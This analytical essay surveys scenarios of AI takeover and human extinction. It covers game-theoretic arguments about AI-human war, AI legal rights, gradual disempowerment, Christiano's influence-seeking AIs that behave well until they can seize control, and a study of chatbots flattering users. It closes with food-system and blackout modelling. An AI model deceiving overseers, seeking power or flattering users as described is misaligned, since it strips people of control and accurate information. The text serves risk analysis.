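If war did break out, it might be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities or stop at a river because each side expects the other to do the same. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that such restraint works best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, where attacking them would endanger the people nearby. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps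 even giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. A territory would give the two sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AI a secure base, and that risk seems to outweigh the benefit.

### Legal rights as a way to make promises credible

Salib and Goldstein propose a different remedy for the lack of trust, letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better at peace than if both attacked. In their model, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

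A treaty in which both sides promise not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI would not work either, since it already expects its owners to shut it down. Simply giving it a right not to be shut down would also fail. Humans would have to give something up every time they honoured that right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep doing so.

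Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. In the model, each side gains 3 per round of trade, so after 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would bring. An attack would end the trading for good, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace as long as they expect the trading to continue with no fixed end.

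The argument is clever but depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. The break-even discount is 0.06% a round. At one round a day, this comes to about 20% a year, so an AI that expected a higher annual risk of being replaced by a newer model would do better to attack. If trade grew more valuable over time, peace would become more attractive again.

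Peace also depends on what each side expects from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI that expects an attack should attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade were worth 6,000, the AI should keep the peace only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. Legal rights might help by showing that humans intend to trade.

The rights could also make an AI rich enough to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they expect the benefits to outweigh the danger in most cases where the rights make any difference.

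### Persuasion, purchase and alliances

An AI might also take power without a fight. It could persuade people that it governs better than they do, or pay them to let it govern. The AIs Karnofsky describes recruit allies partly by threats and deception, but also by sincere promises to treat their supporters well once the AIs are in charge. Many of the people best placed to defend the old order gained when the Soviet Union broke up, and an AI could arrange for generals and ministers to gain from its takeover. Killing people might then be counterproductive. Greenblatt notes that an AI may want to spare people to keep its human allies, at least for a transitional period.

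How much of this counts as a takeover depends partly on the definition. Greenblatt excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. By his definition, an AI that bought most of the world's land and honoured every contract would not have taken over, even if people later realised they had sold too much. It would be a takeover if the AI had bought the land with promises it then broke.

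A society that already depends on AI might give in without being paid to. If switching the systems off would also cut power to hospitals, the government may back down without the AI attacking or even making a threat. This is a strong reason to doubt that a seizure of power must be violent, and it applies best to a civilisation that has handed its infrastructure to AI.

### Would AIs keep to the law?

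The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could live safely alongside AIs that don't share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to live in. They would look for one where they could trade profitably and the law protected them from theft and violence, and would care much less about what the locals valued. He argues that people should likewise want AIs that are capable and law-abiding, because what AIs want hardly matters as long as they get it mainly by trade.

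Once AIs are vastly more capable than people, humans may have little to sell. Hanson compares their position to that of people choosing a country to retire in, who live on what they own and so need their neighbours to respect property. If AIs keep the peace with humans using the same laws they use among themselves, he expects humans to live comfortably on their property in a very rich world. A defender of this view could add that an AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules protecting its own wealth, and might be robbed next.

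The argument that AIs would need a common law is reasonable if there are many of them and none is dominant. If there is one AI, or a great many copies with the same aim, they may have few disputes for a law to settle. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, argued that law is valuable to people largely because they have limited memories, show favouritism and find it hard to coordinate. Advanced AI systems have these limitations to a lesser degree, so they have less reason to value the rule of law.

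Even AIs that need law could deny humans its protection. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free citizens while denying slaves almost every protection, and the citizens' property rights did not collapse as a result. Hanson's retired humans are safe only if the AIs cannot easily distinguish robbing humans from robbing each other, but that distinction seems rather easy to make.

A similar worry applies to any deal in which one side may stop needing the other. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could use their atoms to make a better trading partner. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car.

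Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue long after AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, so it gains by giving a person five designs in exchange for a repair. But the arrangement fails if the energy that keeps the person alive would be worth more to the AI than the repair. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that didn't need humans and had nothing to fear from them would have no incentive to cooperate.

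### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

An AI with nothing to fear from humans has less reason to kill them to gain or keep power, so a weaker AI may need to kill more people than a stronger one. Greenblatt thinks that less powerful AIs are more likely to kill a larger share of the population, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning without doing so. Christiano agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. He considers this reason negligible for a very powerful AI, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources.

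Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak AI has a 50% chance of holding on to power if it spares people and an 80% chance if it kills most of them. For a strong AI, the same killing might raise the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%. The weak AI gains 30 percentage points by killing, while the strong one gains less than a tenth of a point, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the strong AI's gain.

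Soares would dispute the figures for the strong AI, because he thinks humans might build another superintelligence that seriously threatens it. But an AI that can watch every large computer on Earth does not have to kill the people who might use one. A commenter on his post argues that several AI guards for every human would take only a small share of such a civilisation's resources. The critics seem to have the better case on this point, but it removes only one motive for killing. A strong AI could still kill everyone for some other reason, and its strength would make that easier.

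An AI that people can easily control cannot kill very many of them, and one that still relies on human engineers would have to spare at least those engineers. The danger of killing for power is probably greatest when an AI is strong enough to have a chance of winning but too weak to be sure of it. Rivalry between AIs could extend that danger to much stronger systems, because an AI that humans can barely threaten may still be seriously threatened by another AI. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is that powerful AIs were fighting each other and took resources from people in order to win.

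The paradox is about how many people would die in a takeover. It doesn't imply that stronger AI is safer, because a weaker AI is less likely to attempt a takeover or to succeed.

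## How people could lose control, and then die, without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economy, culture and government by giving AI more and more power, even if no AI system ever plotted against them. In its account, these institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions have always needed people in order to function. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a religion needs believers who will teach it to their children. AI could remove that need, and people might then lose their deliberate control as well.

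80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, breaks the argument into six claims, which come to roughly this:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Voting, consumer demand and the need for human labour and thought keep them that way.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
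4. AI may replace people in key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the systems serve people even less.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose their power, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The first five claims are fairly plausible as tendencies. The sixth requires two large steps, from lost influence to permanent powerlessness and from powerlessness to death. The second step usually comes with much less argument.

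### Economy, culture and the state

Most people live on wages, which employers pay because they need workers. People's spending decides much of what companies make. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that use AI. Directors face similar pressure, because the share price falls if they overrule an AI with a better strategy. As people's share of total income shrinks, companies have less reason to make what people want.

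A smaller share of the economy's output need not make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose that people start with all of an economy's output, which grows by 30% a year, and that their share falls by a fifth each year. Their income still rises by 4% a year, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. After twenty years they are about twice as rich but receive only about 1% of output. If their share falls by a quarter each year instead, their income falls by 2.5% a year, because 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, even though the economy grows just as fast.

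Customs have needed living people to carry them, which has crudely limited the spread of self-destructive ones. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and has almost none today. If AI systems write most of the songs, news and arguments, and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread widely even if it ruined everyone who believed it. AI already has a slight influence on how people talk. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in recorded talks began using words that the chatbot favours, such as "delve", more often. But adopting a belief that harms you is a much bigger change than picking up a word.

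Governments that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to keep those workers healthy and reasonably content. They also need officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them, and both can refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building. Automated soldiers would refuse orders only if someone had built them to, and a government funded by taxes on data centres would not depend on a healthy workforce. Ministers would remain in office while AI drafted, applied and interpreted the laws.

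Normally each of these systems can restrain the others. A state can regulate companies, voters can replace a government, and journalists can embarrass both. In a country where AI systems manage the largest companies, a party might propose taxing those companies to support the unemployed. The companies could pay for a campaign against the tax, AI-written news could make it look backward, and the ministry's AI advisers could correctly predict that investment would move abroad. The tax could then fail even though every adviser told the truth and nobody wanted to harm the unemployed. A year later, the government would collect less tax from wages, the companies would be larger, and the government would depend on them more.

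People can depend on AI without becoming permanently powerless. They already leave decisions to pilots, surgeons and central bankers while keeping ways to overrule or replace them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this test, losing the power to tax or regulate AI would matter more than losing any number of jobs.

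### Slow causes and sudden endings

Paul Christiano had told a similar story, which he calls "going out with a whimper", six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts from the fact that trial and error makes AI good at whatever people can measure quickly. People want less crime, but what they can easily measure is reported crime, so an AI that aims to lower the figures may suppress complaints. People correct such problems until the corrections become too complicated for them to work out, and then they leave those to AI as well. Many people really do get richer during this period, so there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

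The other half of his scenario is faster. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behaviour is the best way to get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, and those failures cause others. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. A commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. Another replied that the systems might still prefer a catastrophe if they expected people to take their influence back.

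Christiano expects obvious destruction from this kind of breakdown, but he also describes a quiet version. Military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it, and any attempt to respond runs into the same problem. He calls such cases "bloodless revolutions" because of how control passes to AI, though what follows may be much worse. In the comments, Christiano says that developers could probably build early systems that avoid killing people, even if their goals were wrong in subtler ways. He still expects a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps after about a year. In that case, the quieter period before it would be people's last chance to prevent a violent takeover.

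*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, a single abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to believe anything, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

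In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the causes build up gradually but the collapse itself is violent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires neither a trigger nor a breakdown, in which the economy may work better than ever while people lose their place in it.

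### Farmland for machines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a gradual loss of human control ends in "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, without anyone intending it.

The story begins in 2026, when AI handles so much business correspondence that customers get annoyed if they reach a human. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and middle-class professionals increasingly need one to keep up at work. Many people come to regard their robots as friends, since robots listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are sentient. Many robots argue that they are, because people trained or asked them to. More and more places give some robots the same legal rights as humans. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers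 recommend, the economy improves, and some countries then let AI systems stand for office.

In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for the people who created and supported them. The robots soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and a majority of voters. In one region after another, farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and in some places pollution reaches levels that poison people but not robots. People protest, but they lack the money and votes to back their demands. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

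The dates look early, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It depends more on robots having the vote. A government could give robots property and legal protection without letting newly built ones vote, and people would then keep their majority. It also seems odd that robots who pledge their earnings to charity never buy food for people. So people have several chances to prevent this outcome, though competition could lead them to miss every one.

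Critch and Tsimerman sort possible omnicides by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and give an example of each:

| Who intends to kill | How most people die in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the farmland and people starve |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out |
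| AI systems | After a war, AI uses the survivors as fuel and building material |

If someone intends to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies as a result, the omnicide still counts as intentional. The robotics company's attack therefore qualifies, even though the company means to protect its own employees with a vaccine. Critch and Tsimerman compare this rule to transferred intent in criminal law, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander can be guilty of murdering the bystander.

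Critch and Tsimerman's own unintentional scenario may not count as unintentional under this rule, because the machines deliberately kill the violent protesters. They could answer that everyone else starves because the farms are gone, and would have starved even if the machines had spared the protesters. This answer is reasonable if the protesters had no chance of winning, and the robots do greatly outnumber the humans. But if the protesters could have won the farms back, killing them helped to cause the famine, and the omnicide was intentional under the rule.

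Even the starvation is a borderline case, since many in the story accept it as an inevitable side effect of progress. In English law, a jury may find that a killer intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain to result from his actions, even if he did not want it. By that test, whoever converted the last farms would find it hard to argue that they did not intend the deaths.

The scenario also involves violence, although most of its victims die indirectly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios generally understate this kind of conflict. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and that they treat people as onlookers. His precedents for such conflict include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers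 who smashed threshing machines from 1830. He also expects people to turn on each other, with those who live off the AI economy defending it against those who have lost their jobs to it.

The precedents make revolt seem likely, but not success. The British government crushed the Luddites with thousands of soldiers and a series of hangings, and mechanisation continued. The Swing rioters also faced hanging, or transportation to Australia, yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could easily give the machines up because they saved little money where labour was cheap, but a society that relied on AI for nearly everything would lose a great deal by giving it up. If people notice what is happening, slow disempowerment will probably involve some bloodshed, and they will be less likely to succeed the later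 they resist.

### Why powerless people usually survive

People who lost their influence for good would not necessarily die, since plenty of people with very little power live to old age. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, takes the strong view that humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs hold the real resources.

Pensioners produce little and could not defend themselves by force. Their votes help protect them, and so does the self-interest of workers, most of whom have parents and expect to need pensions themselves. AI systems have no elderly parents and will never retire, so they would not share this motive. They might still obey pension laws, but only while something kept them law-abiding.

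Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained independent. Small states like it survive because conquering them would usually bring little, other states benefit from the rule against conquest, and great powers do not want their rivals to take the territory. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of much stronger countries drove it out, partly because of the oil. People might be safe in the same way if several AI powers restrained one another and wanted a rule against robbing the weak. But this protection is unreliable when the weak have something the strong want and no strong ally. Many of the Indigenous peoples of the Americas were in that position and lost their land, and often their lives.

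Oil states are the closest parallel to a government that does not need its people's labour. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for public jobs and free health care, and life expectancy is in the high seventies. Venezuela is much poorer, and Equatorial Guinea has had dismal public health despite great oil wealth. A government that does not need its people's work may therefore look after them or neglect them. But all these governments are made up of people who have relatives among the governed and reason to fear a revolt, while a government run by AI might have neither.

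People can also die because they cannot afford food that others can. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice faster than rural labourers' wages, so they could no longer buy enough. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than his figures imply. Either way, nobody attacked the labourers, and they could not vote out the colonial government that failed them. Sen later observed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy.

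The machines Critch and Tsimerman describe could starve people in much the same way, by outbidding them for land. This could happen even while people's incomes were rising, if the price of food rose faster. Powerlessness is therefore most dangerous when those in control want the same scarce things that people need to live, and nobody powerful has a reason to object.

### Owners, voters and loyal AI

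In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought argues that people would still have an income after losing their wages, because by default they will own the companies and the computers. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax that pay at more than 50%.

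This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole must grow poor, but it doesn't apply to people who own no capital. Davidson accepts that wealth would become highly concentrated. Beren Millidge doubts that even the owners would stay in control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, few of whom became leaders of the new economy. Owners who no longer understood their businesses would have to trust the AIs running those businesses to keep handing over the profits.

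Even if owners lose control, voters might keep it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a new kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that if AIs became wealthy, people could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute the money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, however, that each time a decision bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next one, until they have the vote and formal authority but no real power. Sen's observation about famine suggests that votes can save lives, but they would do little good if the winning party could not make the machines comply.

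Davidson's main objection is that AI loyal to its users would warn a president or chief executive who was about to lose control. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so he thinks their leaders could agree to avoid a shared disaster. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

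Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its user would not be enough to keep people in control. A loyal AI adviser might truthfully tell a company that it will go bankrupt if it keeps its human staff while its competitors replace theirs. Warning all the companies would not help unless they could make and enforce an agreement. Davidson seems right that a small group of leaders could do this, but if a few dozen people controlled the AI, the other eight billion would still be powerless, and their lives would depend on whether those few dozen cared about them.

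People might also prefer an adviser that doesn't warn them. Davidson builds a stronger version of the argument in which hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and many customers choose products that flatter them and play down the risks. The people who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. He found this version more convincing than he expected.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases where it might distort users' beliefs, supplant their values or lead them to act against those values. The study found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but such potential became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The study measured risk in transcripts, not what happened to users afterwards, and a bad conversation about a relationship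 is very different from losing control of a state. The higher ratings are more worrying than the overall frequency, because companies that train chatbots to please their users could make the problem worse.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. This is true only while they still have the means to do so. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. This seems sensible, because workers can press for such a law while the economy still needs them, and later generations may not be able to.

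Wealth might make up for weak protection. If supporting everyone took only a tiny part of a vast AI economy's output, people might live comfortably on support required by an old law that nobody had bothered to repeal. But help may be withheld even when it would take few resources. In 1943, carrying the grain that officials in India requested would have taken up a small part of Allied shipping, yet the British government repeatedly sent less than they asked for.

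## What happens when connected places are cut off

People can starve when a government is willing to send them food but has no way to deliver it. If AI systems ran the ports, payments and power grids, places could be cut off because those systems failed or because people decided to shut them down. Two works of fiction explored these possibilities long before anyone modelled them.

### Two stories about disconnection

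In Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), people live on more than 150 worlds and step between them through portals. AIs built and operate this network, according to the Publishers Weekly review *Fall of Hyperion*. *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons* (Webb, 2019) describes one AI faction that wants to remove humans altogether, another that would accept a negotiated new order and a third that favours coexistence.

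The AIs attack the human worlds and let the Ousters, a branch of humanity that refused to depend on AI, take the blame. Meina Gladstone, the head of the human government, discovers the deception and learns that the AIs live inside the portal network. She orders her forces to destroy the network. Riots follow, a mob kills her, and civilisation collapses on many of the planets that the portals had connected.

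In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. The story has no hostile AI, but each engineer understands only one part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. The music develops a fault, then the bathwater begins to smell and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain about each problem for a while, then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs everything else needs repair. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. When the Machine stops, the people in the cells die, while a few exiles survive on the surface.

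When a world that imports its grain through a portal is cut off, how long it lasts depends on what it has stored. Forster's people instead lose their own skill to maintain what keeps them alive, so even a full warehouse of spare parts would not save them. Someone who plans to cut a connection can normally prepare for it, but Gladstone could hardly tell billions of people to store food without alerting the AIs, which also ran the communications.

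A story can show that a chain of events makes sense and draw attention to a step that others have overlooked. It can't show how likely the events are or how many people they would kill, because the author decides both. Simmons made many of his worlds unable to support themselves, but he could have given them all farms. He also decided whether Gladstone's sacrifice worked, and in the sequels, set nearly three centuries later, the AIs turn out to have survived.

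Something like the loss of imports has happened on Earth, on a small scale. Marshall Weisler's excavations, described in *Henderson Island Prehistory* (1995), showed that Polynesians on remote Henderson Island imported stone and pearl shell from other islands until around 1450. When European sailors reached Henderson and its neighbour Pitcairn, nobody lived on either. The islanders may have died there or sailed away, and the cause may not have been the loss of imports, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

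### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped with it. It covers outages caused by solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic severe enough to keep essential workers at home. It leaves out an AI that stops running the grid, or a government that shuts such an AI down, but farms would suffer in much the same way if the power stayed off.

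The researchers used maps of wheat, maize, rice and soybean yields from around 2010 to fit a statistical model relating yield to climate, soil, irrigation, nitrogen, pesticides and machinery. They then reduced the inputs to what farmers would have left. In the first year of the scenario, farmers still have diesel, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and electric irrigation pumps no longer work. People slaughter most of the livestock. From the second year, there is no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only added nitrogen. Some transport keeps working throughout.

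| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most where farming is most industrialised. They fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% later in North America and Oceania, and by about 25% and then 44% in Europe and South America. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%. The average loss over both periods is 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs.

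Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they had no suitable global data on seed varieties or farmers' knowledge. Most maize farmers buy hybrid seed from large companies, and seed saved from those crops may yield poorly. A more basic weakness of the method is that people who farm without machinery today already have oxen, hand tools and years of practice, while a farmer in Nebraska who ran out of diesel would have none of these. The rice figures deserve particular caution, because the model implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial farming, put the overall loss at 60%.

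Most countries would also lose 25% to 50% of their food imports, according to *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), which applied the later yield losses to a model of the grain trade. The model assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest, which seems optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30%, the model has it exporting 21 tonnes and eating 49. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 70 tonnes, so its customers would lose 30 tonnes instead of 9. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that export bans can spread, as each country stops selling for fear that it won't be able to buy.

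The trade model also leaves out damage to ships, ports and payments. In a society run by AI, these might fail before harvests do.

Smaller harvests would not starve every country, though. American farmers grow roughly 380 million tonnes of maize a year, most of which becomes animal feed or ethanol. If yields fell by 48%, about 200 million tonnes would remain. Around 240 kilograms of maize has enough calories to feed one person for a year, so the remaining crop could in principle feed more than 800 million people, over twice the US population. People living on maize would be badly nourished, but getting it from Iowa to New York would be the harder problem.

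### How long a city can wait

Suppose that a city has enough food in its shops, warehouses and kitchens for *s* days of normal eating. If people eat a fraction *c* of the normal amount and deliveries continue at a fraction *r* of the normal rate, the food lasts *s*/(*c* − *r*) days. A city with ten days' food could last as follows:

| Amount eaten | Deliveries | How long the food lasts |
|---|---|---|
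| Normal | None | 10 days |
| Half | None | 20 days |
| Half | 30% of normal | 50 days |
| Half | 50% of normal | Indefinitely |

If repairs took 30 days, only a city that both rationed its food and kept some deliveries going would avoid running out. On half rations, restoring 30% of deliveries would make the food last longer than doubling the stock to 20 days' worth, which would last only 40 days without deliveries.

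A city of ten million people could survive on 5,000 tonnes of grain a day, or half a kilogram each, which would fill only 200 large lorries. A government could keep many people alive with a few hundred fuelled lorries, a list of grain stores and a way to direct drivers. But if AI systems had held the list and directed the drivers, losing those systems might leave the lorries idle beside full silos. The world's food reserves, which Moersdorf and colleagues put at four to seven months' supply, would be no use to a city that couldn't reach them.

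When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Western Allies supplied more than two million people by air for nearly a year. They could do this because the rest of the world still had food, fuel and aircraft to spare. Leningrad received much less help after German and Finnish forces cut its land routes in September 1941. By December hunger was killing tens of thousands of people a month, although some food still arrived across Lake Ladoga. Estimates of civilian deaths during the siege range from about 630,000 to more than a million.

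Water would usually run out before food, because most cities need electricity to pump and treat it. Healthy adults can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water. How quickly power returns depends partly on neighbouring grids. When the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025, engineers restored most of the supply within a day, helped by power from France and Morocco. If neighbouring grids had failed too, engineers would have to restart their own without outside power.

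### The claim that 90% would die

The best-known estimate of deaths from a very long blackout began with a novel. In July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett told a hearing on nuclear explosions that could destroy electronics across a continent that he had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after such an attack. The US House Armed Services Committee published the record of the hearing as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). *First Truths* (2016), an article from High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defence, quotes Bartlett at greater length, including his remark that some communities in the hills of North Carolina lose only 80%.

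Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was "in the correct range". He admitted that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, but thought about 30 million could probably survive in a rural economy. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* presents the figure as Graham's warning, though it also quotes the exchange about the novel.

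Graham's reasoning is weak because the roughly 31 million people in the United States in 1860 were not the most that its land could feed. By 1910 the country had 92 million people and still exported grain, although horses and mules did most of the farm work and farmers used almost no synthetic fertiliser. A defender of the estimate could answer that Americans in 1910 had coal-fired railways, more than 20 million working animals and a huge number of people who knew how to farm. Their descendants have very little of this, and most could starve before they rebuilt it. That is a reasonable argument for expecting a terrible transition, but not for choosing 90% over 40%.

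Real blackouts have killed far smaller proportions of the population. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, in *Lights Out* (2012), estimated that the two-day blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some residents waited almost a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 additional deaths over the following five months or so, about 0.09% of the population. The storm itself caused some of those deaths, and many more people would have died if ships and aircraft had not brought fuel, food and generators from the mainland.

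The Puerto Rican proportion is about a thousandth of the one in the novel. Neither is a sound forecast for a whole continent without power for a year, because Puerto Rico was never cut off from outside help and the novelist could choose any number. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate yields, not deaths, and converting yields into deaths would require untested assumptions about rationing, transport and public order. Millions would plausibly die, but the available evidence is too weak to establish whether the proportion would be nearer 5% or 90%.

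### Islands as refuges

Isolation can also protect people. A place that needs little from abroad suffers less when trade stops, and the sea keeps out armies, refugees and, for a while, disease. In *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of "Nodes of Persisting Complexity"* (2021), Nick King and Aled Jones looked for countries that might keep an organised technical society while others collapsed. They compared how much food and energy each country could produce, how isolated it was and what it could manufacture. New Zealand came out best, and Iceland, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia also did well.

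Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson reached a similar conclusion about a different disaster in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing scenarios* (2023). They found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably keep feeding their people in most of the scenarios they examined. But a country that grows enough food can still depend on imported fuel. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so in a long isolation it would run out of diesel for the tankers that collect milk from farms.

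The harm also depends on what the island's connections carry. If AI in a foreign data centre ran New Zealand's dams and dairies, a broken data cable could do more harm than a missing cargo ship. Distance would also protect islands much less if they all used the same AI, because every copy could fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

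An island protects people from an AI only if the AI ignores them or can't reach them. Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green argue in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019) that islands could protect people from many lesser dangers. An AI that stopped running other countries' freight might never harm Vanuatu, but one that set out to kill everyone could send weapons there.

### How many survivors are enough

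A minimum viable population is the smallest isolated population with a good chance of surviving for a long time. One common definition requires a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. The number depends on the species, the place and how much bad luck biologists allow for, so no single figure applies to humans.

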